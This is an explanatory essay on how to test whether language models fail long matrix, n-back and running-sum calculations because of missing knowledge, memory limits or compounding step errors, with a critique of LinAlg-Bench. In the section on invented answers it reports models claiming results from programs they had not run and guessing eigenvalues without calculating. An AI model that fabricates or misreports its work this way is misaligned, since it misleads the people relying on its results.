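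A step test should also ask for each result in the direction in which the procedure needs it, because a model may answer a question correctly in one direction but not in the other. Zhang describes work by Berglund and colleagues (2023) on this "reversal curse", in which GPT-4 answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79% of the time but reverse questions, which ask for the mother's son, only 33% of the time. An experimenter who asked only the reverse questions would have underestimated what GPT-4 knew.

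### Small problems, ordinary and unusual

A model that solves small problems can choose and combine the steps, at least at that size. If most of its errors on those problems are calculation, precision or rounding errors, it probably knows the method. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), for example, classified wrong answers to everyday calculation problems and found that 33.4% were calculation errors, 34.7% were precision or rounding errors, and only 13.4% came from choosing the wrong method or formula.

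Good scores on small problems can still come from a memorised template. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* summarises GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study in which Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in school mathematics problems and found that accuracy could fall significantly. Adding irrelevant numerical information lowered it by up to 65% in some models. Using random numbers guards against memorised answers. For example, a 3×3 matrix with whole-number entries from −9 to 9 has about 320 billion versions, too many for a model to have seen more than a small share.

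Random numbers don't guard against a shortcut that works only at small sizes, such as the rule of Sarrus for 3×3 determinants. To rule that out, the experimenter needs small problems on which the shortcut and the general method give different answers. One example is the determinant of the 4×4 matrix with rows (0, 2, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 7). The correct answer is −210, which takes three multiplications and a change of sign. A model that extends the diagonal rule to 4×4 gets 0, because every diagonal contains a zero. The correct calculation takes little working memory, so a wrong answer points to missing knowledge.

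Passing many such problems is strong evidence that the model has a general method. It doesn't show that the model will use that method on a larger problem, where it may switch to a shortcut or try to estimate the answer. Very sparse matrices can also mislead, since a model may know a special rule for them. A good set therefore includes matrices with only one or two rows that are all zeros except for one entry, which still require an ordinary 3×3 or 2×2 determinant.

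### Carrying out a supplied procedure

If the prompt contains the whole procedure, the model doesn't need to remember it from training. If the model then solves small problems but fails on large ones with the same instructions, a missing rule can't explain the failures on the large problems. Researchers have used this check on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and Sinha and colleagues used it in their running-total task.

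A model may ignore the procedure in the prompt and use a familiar one instead. An experimenter can detect this by altering a rule, but not by testing a standard algorithm. For example, the experimenter can tell the model to expand a 3×3 determinant with the signs plus, plus, minus instead of the usual plus, minus, plus. If the model returns the ordinary determinant, it has not followed the prompt.

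*Instruction Capacity* uses a procedure that no model could have learned beforehand. The prompt lists rules that each replace one word with another, and the model applies them to a meaningless text while a program checks every replacement. In 642,430 such trials, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini could apply about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, or 18 to 19 when every word needed replacing. The prompt contained all the rules, so the drop in accuracy with more rules did not come from a lack of knowledge. A version with one or two rules tests whether the model understands the instruction, while a version with 40 tests how it performs under load. If the model fails the short version, it may have misread the instruction, in which case the long version does not measure capacity.

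### The n-back dispute

Psychologists and computer scientists ran into this problem with the n-back task. Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the model gpt-3.5-turbo 50 sequences of 24 letters for each n from 1 to 3, one letter at a time. Each sequence contained 8 matches. The model replied "m" for a match and a dash otherwise. They scored it by its sensitivity,

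d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and 69% hits with 31% false alarms gives about 1.

Gong and colleagues took a d′ of about 1 to mean that a model had reached its limit. ChatGPT's d′ fell to that level at n = 3, where people's performance also drops sharply, so they put its capacity at about 3. Feedback and step-by-step reasoning did not remove the decline. GPT-4 did far better, but they didn't test it beyond 3-back because of the cost.

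The replies "m" and a dash don't show which letter the model compared with the current one. The instruction was also hard to parse, since it asked for a letter "the same as the previous two letter(s) ago". Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, reused the letter sequences but first showed each model a complete solved sequence and had it name both letters before judging whether they matched. They could then count how often the model named the letter n places back.

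| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 14% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Under 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B named the letter one place back almost every time, so it was accurately doing the 1-back task instead. Hu and Lewis then gave it short practice sequences with corrections, but in ten attempts it never got two in a row right. Gemma 2 27B began with the right task and drifted to 1-back about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis planted 1-back answers in its record, it gave more of them afterwards, another case of errors leading to more errors.

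Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of these results. Llama 3.1 70B clearly understood the task, yet the share of letters it named correctly fell to 57% at 10-back. Worked examples of every easier version raised that to 72%. Reciting the last n letters before each answer also improved scores, even for the weakest models, but recitation both reduces the memory load and makes the task clearer, so either could explain the gain.

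Later work has revived the memory explanation in a different form. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a two-layer transformer can learn working-memory tasks perfectly, while large pretrained models still get worse as the load rises. They attribute the decline to interference between items. Gong, who was also first author on the ChatGPT study, reached a similar conclusion in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026). Gong tested 15 models with up to 14 billion weights, gave them three solved sequences, and showed them the correct answers to earlier items so that mistakes could not accumulate. The median d′ still fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back.

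Gong also checked whether models were doing the wrong task by finding which k-back rule best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting rule differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at 4-back or higher. Most errors came on lures, which are letters that repeat at a nearby but wrong distance. At 2-back, models called a median 79% of neighbouring lures a match, against 4% of other non-matches. A simple classifier identified 95% of those false alarms as lures from the models' activations. Blurring the identity of the other letters inside the network raised d′ in 42 of 43 comparisons, by a median of 0.60, while sharpening attention to the target added 0.05.

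These experiments are good evidence that the position of the matching letter was available but the models failed to use it. They don't quite settle whether the models understood the task. A model that answered "match" whenever a letter had appeared recently would also wrongly answer "match" to neighbouring lures, and blurring the other letters would help it too. Its answers could still fit the instructed k-back rule better than any other rule. Asking the models to name the letter, as Hu and Lewis did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

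The original test is now too easy for strong models. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, ran ten memory tasks, including 1-back to 3-back, on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and seven other models. All nine models scored near the maximum, including some with 8 billion weights, the same size as one that failed in Hu and Lewis's experiment. The result must therefore depend heavily on the prompt, the scoring or the exact model. Wang and colleagues scored only whether each answer was right, which is more forgiving than requiring the model to name the letter.

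### A short protocol

The numbers below are a practical minimum. The experimenter should divide each set of 50 among at least five wordings, since a single wording can hide or create a failure. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) used 30 wordings and layouts per task, but still could not tell whether models failed to report the middle letter of a string because the other letters distracted them or because they had trouble with the idea of a centre.

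| Check | Items | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the procedure | 5 wordings | Names a method that works at the size where the model fails |
| Perform each kind of step, with values from failed long runs | 50 per kind | 45 correct |
| Solve small random problems | 50 | 45 correct |
| Solve small problems on which known shortcuts fail | 50 | 45 correct |
| Carry out the supplied procedure on small problems | 50 | 45 correct |
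| Carry out an altered or invented version | 50 | 45 correct, with few answers that fit the familiar version |

A program should score the answers. *Instruction Capacity* cites a test with ten simultaneous instructions in which a language model acting as judge passed 65.7% of answers and a program passed 21.3%. Yes-or-no answers are also a poor choice, because a model that always replied "no match" to the original n-back sequences would have been right two times out of three.

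A score of 45 out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. That shows the model knows the procedure, because a model that relied on a shortcut would fail nearly every problem designed to break that shortcut. But the score isn't enough to predict success on long problems, because even a model that gets 50 out of 50 steps right could have a true error rate of almost 6%. At that rate, it would complete a 60-step calculation without a mistake about 3% of the time.

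If the model solves the shortcut-breaking problems and performs every kind of step correctly, the experimenter can assume it knows the procedure and look for another cause of its failure on long problems. If it succeeds only when the prompt contains the procedure, it has a knowledge gap. If it fails even on small problems with the procedure in the prompt, the experimenter should compare its answers with those that likely misreadings would produce, as Hu and Lewis did with the 1-back task, before testing longer problems.

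## Holding the algorithm fixed while the problem grows

A common test for a capacity limit gives a model the same kind of problem at several sizes. If one procedure works at every size, and the model carries it out correctly on small problems, then the model knows the procedure, and its failure on a larger problem must have a cause other than missing knowledge. The test doesn't rely on the model's description of its own method, and a computer can generate and mark as many problems as needed.

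This reasoning is sound if the procedure is the same at every size, if the model used it on the small problems, and if nothing else that matters changes as the problem grows. The last condition almost never holds, because a larger problem has more steps, a longer text and usually larger numbers. Even if a size test rules out missing knowledge, the failure could still come from poor planning, slips or a memory limit.

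Ordinary benchmarks are little help because they report one average score over a fixed set of questions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such averages hide how performance changes as problems get harder, and that models may have seen the questions in training. *BeyondBench* (2025) addresses the risk of prior exposure by generating new problems at three levels of difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) uses puzzles whose size can be increased, and finds that accuracy falls to almost zero beyond a certain size.

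*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fits two curves to each model's results. One describes how many problems the model solves, which falls exponentially with the size n:

solved(n) ∝ e^(−n/ν)

The other describes the average length of its correct answers as a power of n. The decay scale ν measures capability in a single number. If two models start from the same point, the one with twice the ν solves problems twice as large at the same success rate.

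### Two ways to calculate a determinant

Determinants suit this kind of test, and two general methods for calculating them are in common use.

Cofactor expansion, the textbook method for finding a determinant, works along the first row. It multiplies each entry by the determinant of the smaller matrix left after deleting that entry's row and column, then alternately adds and subtracts the products. It finds each smaller determinant the same way until only 2×2 matrices remain. Gaussian elimination instead subtracts multiples of each row from the rows below it until every entry below the diagonal is zero, then multiplies the diagonal entries. Swapping two rows changes the sign of the result.

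The matrix with rows (2, −1, 3), (0, 4, −2) and (−1, 1, 5) has determinant 54. Expansion along the first row gives 2 × 22 − (−1) × (−2) + 3 × 4 = 54. Elimination adds half of the first row to the third, which becomes (0, 1/2, 13/2), and then subtracts one eighth of the second row, which leaves (0, 0, 27/4). The diagonal product is 2 × 4 × 27/4 = 54. Elimination produces fractions along the way even though the determinant is a whole number.

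The number of operations grows at very different rates for expansion and elimination. *Computation*, a section of the textbook Applied Discrete Structures, counts the multiplications in an expansion. An n×n determinant needs n smaller determinants and n further multiplications, so M(n) = n × M(n−1) + n, starting from M(2) = 2. That gives 9, 40 and 205 for n = 3, 4 and 5, matching *A038156* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Another OEIS entry gives the total including additions, which is e × n! rounded down, minus 2. The count for elimination follows the method in notes from MIT (2015), with one division to find the multiple of a row and then one multiplication for each entry that changes.

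| Size | Expansion: multiplications | Expansion: additions and subtractions | Expansion: alternating signs | Elimination: multiplications and divisions | Elimination: subtractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 4×4 | 40 | 23 | 16 | 23 | 14 |
| 5×5 | 205 | 119 | 85 | 44 | 30 |

The elimination figures include the final product of the diagonal. At 3×3, elimination and expansion take about the same number of multiplications and divisions, but at 5×5 expansion takes almost five times as many. For large matrices, according to College of Charleston's *Operation Counts for Solving Simultaneous Linear Equations*, elimination needs roughly n³/3 multiplications and n²/2 divisions, whereas the operation count for expansion grows like n!.

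A larger problem takes more work even when the algorithm stays the same. A model that expands a 5×5 determinant does about 23 times as many multiplications as it does for a 3×3 one.

### LinAlg-Bench

Agarwal and colleagues built LinAlg-Bench to keep the algorithm fixed and change only the size of the matrix. Besides determinants, it has eight other tasks. The simplest are writing out a matrix's transpose and adding up its diagonal (the trace). Three involve multiplying matrices or vectors, and two ask for the rank (the number of non-zero rows left after elimination) or the nullity (the size minus the rank). The hardest asks for the eigenvalues, each of which makes the determinant zero when subtracted from every diagonal entry.

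Each size has 220 problems: 50 determinants, 30 eigenvalue problems and 20 of each other kind. The three sizes total 660 problems, and ten models answered each one, giving 6,600 responses. The researchers ran the models between December 2025 and May 2026 at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token. They computed the correct answers with SymPy, a program for exact algebra. The prompt did not specify a method.

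The researchers sorted the models into three tiers by their determinant scores at 5×5. The table gives the number correct out of 50.

| Tier | Model | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 48 | 49 | 45 |
| 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50 | 47 | 37 |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | 50 | 50 | 27 |
| 2 | Mistral Large | 50 | 47 | 18 |
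| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 39 | 6 |
| 3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 43 | 2 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | Qwen2.5-72B | 46 | 13 | 0 |

Tier 1 averaged 99%, 98% and 91% at the three sizes, tier 2 averaged 100%, 97% and 45%, and tier 3 averaged 97.5%, 53% and 4%. The tiers are defined by the 5×5 scores, which partly explains the gaps at that size. The almost equal scores at 3×3 are more informative, because they show that a test at that size alone would have rated Llama 3.3 70B as highly as o1.

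Across all ten models, the failure rate rose from 1.4% to 20.2% to 53.0% on determinants, from 24.0% to 74.3% to 98.7% on eigenvalues, and from 2% to 15% to 17.5% on rank. Failure rates on trace and transpose stayed at or near zero, and those on matrix multiplication were 0.5%, 1.5% and 7.5%. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on the three multiplication tasks fell from 100% to 78%, although Agarwal and colleagues describe the arithmetic tasks as essentially flat.

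The researchers take the contrast between rank and determinants as a sign that determinants strain working memory in a way that row operations do not. The two tasks also differ in how much an arithmetic error affects the answer. A wrong fraction during elimination usually leaves the number of non-zero rows unchanged, so the rank can still come out right, but the same error makes the determinant wrong.

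### From slips to invented answers

To see how the failures changed, Agarwal and colleagues labelled all 1,156 wrong responses according to the first step that went wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the ten models under test, proposed each label and then checked it in a separate call, and the researchers resolved recurring disagreements. They also labelled 593 responses by hand, and the automatic labels matched these 92.6% of the time overall and 89.7% at 5×5.

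| First error | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 33 | 123 | 114 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 29 | 76 | 118 |
| Abandoned or invented calculation | 17 | 107 | 312 |
| Misread matrix | 8 | 15 | 47 |
| Wrong method from the start | 1 | 17 | 41 |
| Value stated correctly, misremembered much later | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| All others | 12 | 54 | 23 |
| Total | 100 | 394 | 662 |

At 3×3, most wrong answers came from models that attempted the calculation and made a mistake. At 5×5, the largest group of wrong answers came from models that gave up on the calculation or made something up. This group included the eigenvalue responses in which models reported results from programs they had not run.

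Some invented answers were plausible. Of 20 outright guesses, 17 kept the eigenvalues within a standard limit on their size, and 9 had eigenvalues that added up to the matrix's trace, as they must. Only one passed a stricter check, that the eigenvalues multiply to give the determinant. The models had evidently learned some facts about eigenvalues and produced numbers that fitted the ones that were easiest to satisfy.

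### The case for a working-memory limit

Agarwal and colleagues offer three arguments that these failures come from a working-memory limit.

A model that expands a determinant must keep its place at several nested levels, including which sign comes next at each level. The models could do this at 3×3 but many couldn't at 5×5, although the method was the same and they could describe it. The strongest evidence for a working-memory limit comes from errors in the alternating signs. Only one of the 3×3 determinant failures began with a misapplied alternating sign, but 60 of the 101 failures at 4×4 did, while the number of signs to apply rose only about fivefold. In one response, GPT-4o used the pattern plus, minus, minus, plus and repeated the mistake in later expansions, which looks like a model losing its place.

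The second argument is that the kinds of failure changed as the problems grew. Slips in signs, arithmetic and copying fell from 64% of failures at 3×3 to about 35% at 5×5, while the share of abandoned and invented calculations nearly tripled. Most of these were abandoned outright, which never happened at 3×3. If the models had simply slipped more often on larger problems, every kind of error should have increased together. The researchers interpret the change as a switch from one mode of failure to another at the point where the load becomes too great.

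The third argument is that three kinds of error appeared only at the larger sizes: misremembering a value from much earlier, getting stuck in a loop, and confusing variables in a long algebraic expression. All three would be expected from a model that can't keep track of its work. By contrast, errors in copying from one line to the next, which doesn't require long memory, fell from 2 to 1 to 0 as the problems grew.

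The researchers add that training data can't explain the pattern, because it appears in models with different designs and training. Ten models are far too few to settle such a broad claim.

### How far the error labels support it

The third argument depends on 27 of 1,156 cases. Sixteen of the 27 are loops, and the labelling scheme allows loops and confused variables only in eigenvalue problems, so neither label could have appeared on a determinant calculation of any size. Agarwal and colleagues describe how Qwen3-235B got stuck at 4×4 by testing one rational number after another as the root of a polynomial whose roots are irrational. This is a poor choice of method, and a model with unlimited memory would loop in the same way.

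The remaining evidence is also thin. Confused variables occurred twice, and the checking stage rarely agreed with that label. Misremembered values occurred nine times, and at 5×5 the checking stage agreed with the label in only 57% of cases. The researchers exclude labels with less than 70% agreement from their analysis of how errors are distributed, but they still use these three labels to argue for a memory limit. Misremembered values made up about 1% of failures at 5×5. At that rate, only about one would be expected among the 100 failures at 3×3.

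The second argument is weaker when the tasks are considered separately. The table gives the share of failures in which the model abandoned or invented the calculation.

| Task | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinants | 0 of 7 | 0 of 101 | 72 of 265 |
| Eigenvalues | 14 of 72 | 102 of 223 | 237 of 296 |
| The other seven tasks | 3 of 21 | 5 of 70 | 3 of 101 |

The switch at 4×4 occurred almost entirely on eigenvalues. On 4×4 determinants no model gave up, and 84 of the 101 failures began with a wrong sign. Even at 5×5, 73% of the determinant failures began with an error other than giving up. Across all tasks, sign and arithmetic errors rose from 62 to 199 to 232 as the matrices grew, and their share of failures fell only because invented answers increased faster.

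The four tier 3 models also accounted for most of the abandoned determinant problems. Each model had only 30 eigenvalue problems at 5×5, so at least 61 of the 75 abandoned or invented answers on other tasks must have come from these models.

The way these models gave up doesn't fit an overloaded working memory well. A model that runs out of working memory should get partway through the calculation first. But in a response given as a typical example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "computing the determinant directly is complex", calculated none of the smaller determinants, and guessed. It stopped before it had any intermediate results to remember, as a model trained to give short answers might.

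### Forcing elimination

At 5×5, the models that scored well mostly used elimination, and those that scored badly mostly used expansion. Agarwal and colleagues first suspected that the low scores came from the amount of computation expansion requires. To test this, they took five models that relied on expansion and gave each one 5×5 determinants it had already got wrong, with a new prompt that forbade expansion and set out the procedure for elimination.

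The change fixed few wrong answers. Mistral Large solved 7 of 26 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 1 of 19, GPT-4o 1 of 49, Llama 3.3 70B none of 30 and Qwen2.5-72B none of 50. All five models usually completed the first two steps correctly. Most of the first mistakes came at steps 3 and 4, where the models had to calculate with fractions from earlier steps, and one wrong numerator made everything after it wrong.

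For the four models that barely improved, this is good evidence that an inefficient choice of method wasn't the whole problem. A missing rule is also an unlikely cause, because the prompt supplied the procedure. But we can't tell from this experiment how much the change of method helped or hurt, because it included only problems the models had already failed. The researchers compare Mistral Large's 27% with its original score of 36% on all 50 problems and conclude that it did not recover. The right comparison is with a second attempt at the same 26 problems using the original prompt, which they did not run. Elimination helped on more than a quarter of the problems if the model would have failed them all again, but made things slightly worse if it would have solved a third.

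The switch also replaced many easy operations with fewer hard ones. Subtracting 17/3 of one row from another takes several whole-number calculations per entry, so the 44 operations in the earlier table are not comparable with 44 operations on single digits. Agarwal and colleagues similarly describe expansion as a broad set of independent whole-number steps and elimination as a chain of dependent fractions.

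They attribute the failure to models' inability to keep their numbers exact along such a chain, which they call a capacity constraint. Errors spreading from one step to the next would produce the same result without any limit on memory. The timing favours this simpler explanation, since the first mistakes came within the first four of ten elimination steps. At that point the transcript was short and the model needed only the current matrix, which it had just written down.

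Some models can handle chains of fractions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, o1 and Qwen3-235B used elimination on 82% to 88% of the 5×5 determinants and scored between 90% and 100%.

### Whether the algorithm was fixed

The first argument, which relies on size alone, assumes that each model used the same method at every size. Many did not, because the prompt left the choice of method open. Between 4×4 and 5×5 matrices, the share of determinants solved by expansion fell from 30% to 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and from 56% to 28% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 14% to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For these models, the benchmark compares one method on smaller matrices with a mixture of methods on larger ones.

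Only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B used expansion on every determinant at both 4×4 and 5×5. GPT-4o was already failing at 4×4, so Llama is the better comparison. Its correct answers fell from 43 to 2; a constant error rate per multiplication would have left it with about 23. But at least 11 of its 48 failures at 5×5 were abandoned or invented calculations, so slips weren't the only cause of the drop.

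The rule of Sarrus works only for 3×3 determinants, so a model that knew no other method would fail at 4×4. Eight of the ten models got at least 39 out of 50 at 4×4, so they probably know another method. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B may not, but most 4×4 failures began with a misapplied sign, which suggests that the models were attempting an expansion.

The eigenvalue task does change with size. Its first stage is always a determinant, but the second requires the roots of a polynomial whose degree equals the size of the matrix. General formulas exist for degrees 3 and 4, but no formula of that kind can exist for degree 5. The benchmark's task descriptions state that the 5×5 problems have whole-number answers, in which case trying small whole numbers would work. Yet the four correct solutions, three from DeepSeek-V3.2 and one from o1, found the roots numerically by repeatedly halving an interval.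 A model that solved every 4×4 problem with the formula for degree 4 would need a new method at 5×5, so its failure there could be a knowledge gap. The ten models together also got only 4 of 300 answers right on this task, which is little evidence of why any one of them failed.

### What else grew, and how sure the scores are

The numbers grew with the matrices, so the individual steps also got harder. With entries between −9 and 9, the largest possible determinant rises from 2,916 at 3×3 to 2,834,352 at 5×5.

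The number of steps grew much faster than the memory load. The n active signs that an expansion needs are proportional to n, so they don't support Agarwal and colleagues' argument that the load rises faster than that. A model that works through an expansion in order needs to hold a running total and the entry that will multiply the next result at each level of nesting. That is about two values at 3×3 and six at 5×5, and a model that writes out its steps can put them all on the page. Over the same range, the number of multiplications grew 23-fold. When a size test changes both the number of steps and the memory load, we can't tell which caused a failure.

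DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B were also allowed twice as many output tokens as the other models. This difference probably mattered little, since only 21 of the 1,156 wrong responses ended without an answer. It would matter more with larger matrices, because a full expansion takes 1,236 multiplications at 6×6 and 8,659 at 7×7.

Each model attempted each problem once. The researchers give no margins of error because they tested every problem in the set, but for readers who want to know about 5×5 determinants in general, the 50 matrices are only a sample. GPT-5.2's 27 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 67%.

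Some results also differ within the same paper. GPT-5.2 got all 50 of its 4×4 determinants right in the main test but only 23 of 30 in a separate test that used LaTeX notation. On 5×5 determinants, Mistral Large scored 36% and GPT-5.2 scored 54% in the main results, but a table of solution methods lists Mistral Large at 54% and GPT-5.2 at 48%, which reverses their order. The broad pattern still holds, because no plausible error would turn GPT-4o's 0 out of 50 into a good score, but the order of the models in the middle is much less certain.

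### Rules for a sound size-scaling test

1. Start at a size where known shortcuts fail. For determinants that means 4×4, or 3×3 matrices with a prompt that requires expansion and a check that the model used it.

2. Name the method in the prompt, and have a program check each transcript for it. Report the scores separately for responses that followed the method and those that didn't.

3. Choose a task whose method stays the same at every size in the test. Determinants qualify, but eigenvalues do so only if the experimenter guarantees whole-number answers and tells the models.

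4. Control the difficulty of the arithmetic. One way is to multiply two triangular matrices with small whole-number entries, the lower one with 1s on its diagonal. Elimination on the resulting matrix never produces a fraction, and the determinant is the product of the upper matrix's diagonal. If a model copes with these matrices but not with random ones of the same size, its trouble lies with the fractions and not with the length of the chain.

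5. Use at least five sizes, with new problems at each. Three sizes can't distinguish a sudden collapse from a smooth but steep decline. With five or more, an experimenter can fit a decay curve and a separate curve for output length, as in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*.

6. Give every model the same output limit, several times longer than a complete worked solution at the largest size.

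7. Run each problem several times and report margins of error. Repeated runs also show whether a model always fails the same matrices or fails different ones each time, which suggests random slips.

8. Analyse the errors for one task at a time. A change in the mixture of tasks among the failures can look like a change in how the models fail.

9. Test any intervention on all the problems, including those the model solved before, and run the original prompt again alongside it. Otherwise the experimenter can't separate the effect of the new prompt from ordinary variation between runs.

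## Checking whether small errors at each step already explain the failure

A model that makes occasional errors will fail long calculations more often than short ones, even if its memory handles both equally well. Before blaming a memory limit, an experimenter should work out how steeply accuracy would fall with length from those errors alone.

### The baseline

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, that a slip at one step doesn't change the chance of a slip at another, and that no later step repairs a mistake. A calculation of T steps then succeeds only if every step is right:

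P(success) = p × p × … × p = p^T

The horizon length is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When s is one half, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has a horizon of about 693. When p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

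Expanding a 3×3, 4×4 or 5×5 determinant takes 9, 40 or 205 multiplications. A model that gets 99.5% of multiplications right, and makes no other mistakes, would solve 96%, 82% and 36% of these determinants. Its error rate per multiplication is the same at all three sizes, even though its score drops sharply between 4×4 and 5×5.

The formula also predicts the score at one size from the score at another. If the error rate stays the same, then

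success at T₂ steps = (success at T₁ steps)^(T₂/T₁)

A model that solves 82% of 40-step problems should solve 0.82^(205/40), or 36%, of 205-step problems. A much lower score means something else gets worse with size, as it did for Llama 3.3 70B in the determinant tests.

A small change in the estimate of p changes the prediction a lot. At 205 steps, an error rate of 0.5% gives 36% success and an error rate of 1% gives 13%. Suppose an experimenter checks 5,000 steps, about the number of multiplications in 25 full expansions of 5×5 determinants, and finds 25 errors. The true error rate could still be from about 0.3% to 0.7%, which puts the predicted success rate between 24% and 54%.

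### Where the first error falls

Different patterns of error can produce the same overall score. A model with a 1% error rate at every step completes 37% of 100-step problems, and so does a model with a 0.1% error rate for the first 80 steps and a 4.5% error rate for the last 20. But the first error occurs within the first 50 steps in 62% of the first model's failures and 8% of the second's.

The right quantity to plot is the error rate among runs that are still free of errors:

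λ(t) = (runs whose first error is at step t) / (runs with no error before step t)

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a term from survival analysis, the hazard λ(t), for the chance of an error at step t given no earlier errors. The chance of an error-free run is then the product of 1 − λ(t) over all the steps. If λ is the same at every step, this product is the baseline p^T, with p = 1 − λ.

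Raw counts of first errors can mislead because fewer error-free runs remain at each step, so the count falls after step 1 even if the error rate is constant. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found that first errors in the reasoning of 14 models peaked at steps 3 to 5, and took this as evidence that early mistakes in logic are the main cause of failure. A constant error rate could produce most of such a peak.

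The table shows what each pattern predicts if the steps themselves are equally hard.

| Pattern | Error rate in runs still free of errors | Error rate after a first error | Effect of planting errors in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | Flat | Unchanged | None |
| Errors that lead to more errors | Flat | Higher | Accuracy falls as more are planted |
| Limit reached at a particular load | Low, then a jump at that load | Follows the load | Little |
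| Longer text makes every step harder | Gradual rise | Follows the length | Little |

A model's mistakes can't affect its first error, because it has made none before then. They can make later steps less accurate, but they can't lower the chance of an error-free run, which is still p^T. An experimenter who records only whether the whole run was correct therefore can't detect this effect on later steps.

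Differences in difficulty between problems complicate the comparison. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps in half the problems and on 10% of steps in the other half. At the first step the average error rate is 5.5%. After 30 steps, most runs on the hard problems already contain an error, and the average rate among the runs without one is 1.5%, although the rate hasn't changed for any single problem. Such a mixture can hide a rising error rate but can't create one. It also gives runs that already contain an error a higher error rate on later steps, because more of them are on hard problems. Inserting errors at random avoids this second effect.

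Each step also has to be marked against the model's own previous value. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a written count of the records it had processed, then changed one count in its history to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Every later step was wrong when marked against the true count, even though the model was still adding 1 correctly.

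*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* marked steps in this way for ten models that usually showed their work. The average share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% in 5-step procedures to 28% in 95-step procedures. The baseline predicts most of this drop. A model that errs on 3.9% of steps should complete, on average, 89% of a 5-step procedure before its first error and 25% of a 95-step one. Because the figures are averages over models with different error rates, they can't show whether any one model's rate rose. Errors in keeping track, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, grew from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors as the procedures got longer, which is one sign of a problem beyond random slips.

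### A running sum with everything supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total task to measure execution alone. The prompt included a dictionary that assigned each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the user gave one word, and the model had to reply with only the new total.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion on 100 sequences each. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a horizon of at most 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, with no sign of the gains tapering off, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

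Under the baseline formula, a horizon of 15 turns implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% a turn, even though the models are nearly perfect at the start. The first turn is easier because the total begins at zero, so it requires only a lookup, while every later turn requires a lookup and an addition within a few tokens. Accuracy on the first turn therefore overstates how reliably the models could perform an ordinary step.

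Tests of the separate subtasks support this reading. Models were almost perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers when tested on each alone. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly with the number of turns, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the total up to date while retrieving information. A small share of the errors were in the answer's format, as when some Qwen3 models wrote the sum inside the answer field, for example "39 + 51 = 90". The researchers counted this as wrong because it included a written step.

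Performance depended on whether the words arrived one at a time or in groups, though under the baseline it should not, because only the total number of steps matters. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did worst with medium-sized groups. The chance of an error at each step evidently depends on how the steps are arranged.

The researchers also gave newer models all the words in a single turn and searched for the longest list each model could add with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table gives the error rate each result would imply under the baseline formula.

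| Model (2025) | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's horizon was five times Claude Sonnet 4's, but the implied accuracies per step are 99.99% and 99.95%. That difference would hardly show up on a benchmark of short questions. The figures are rough, since the researchers tested these models on only 20 to 50 problems at a time.

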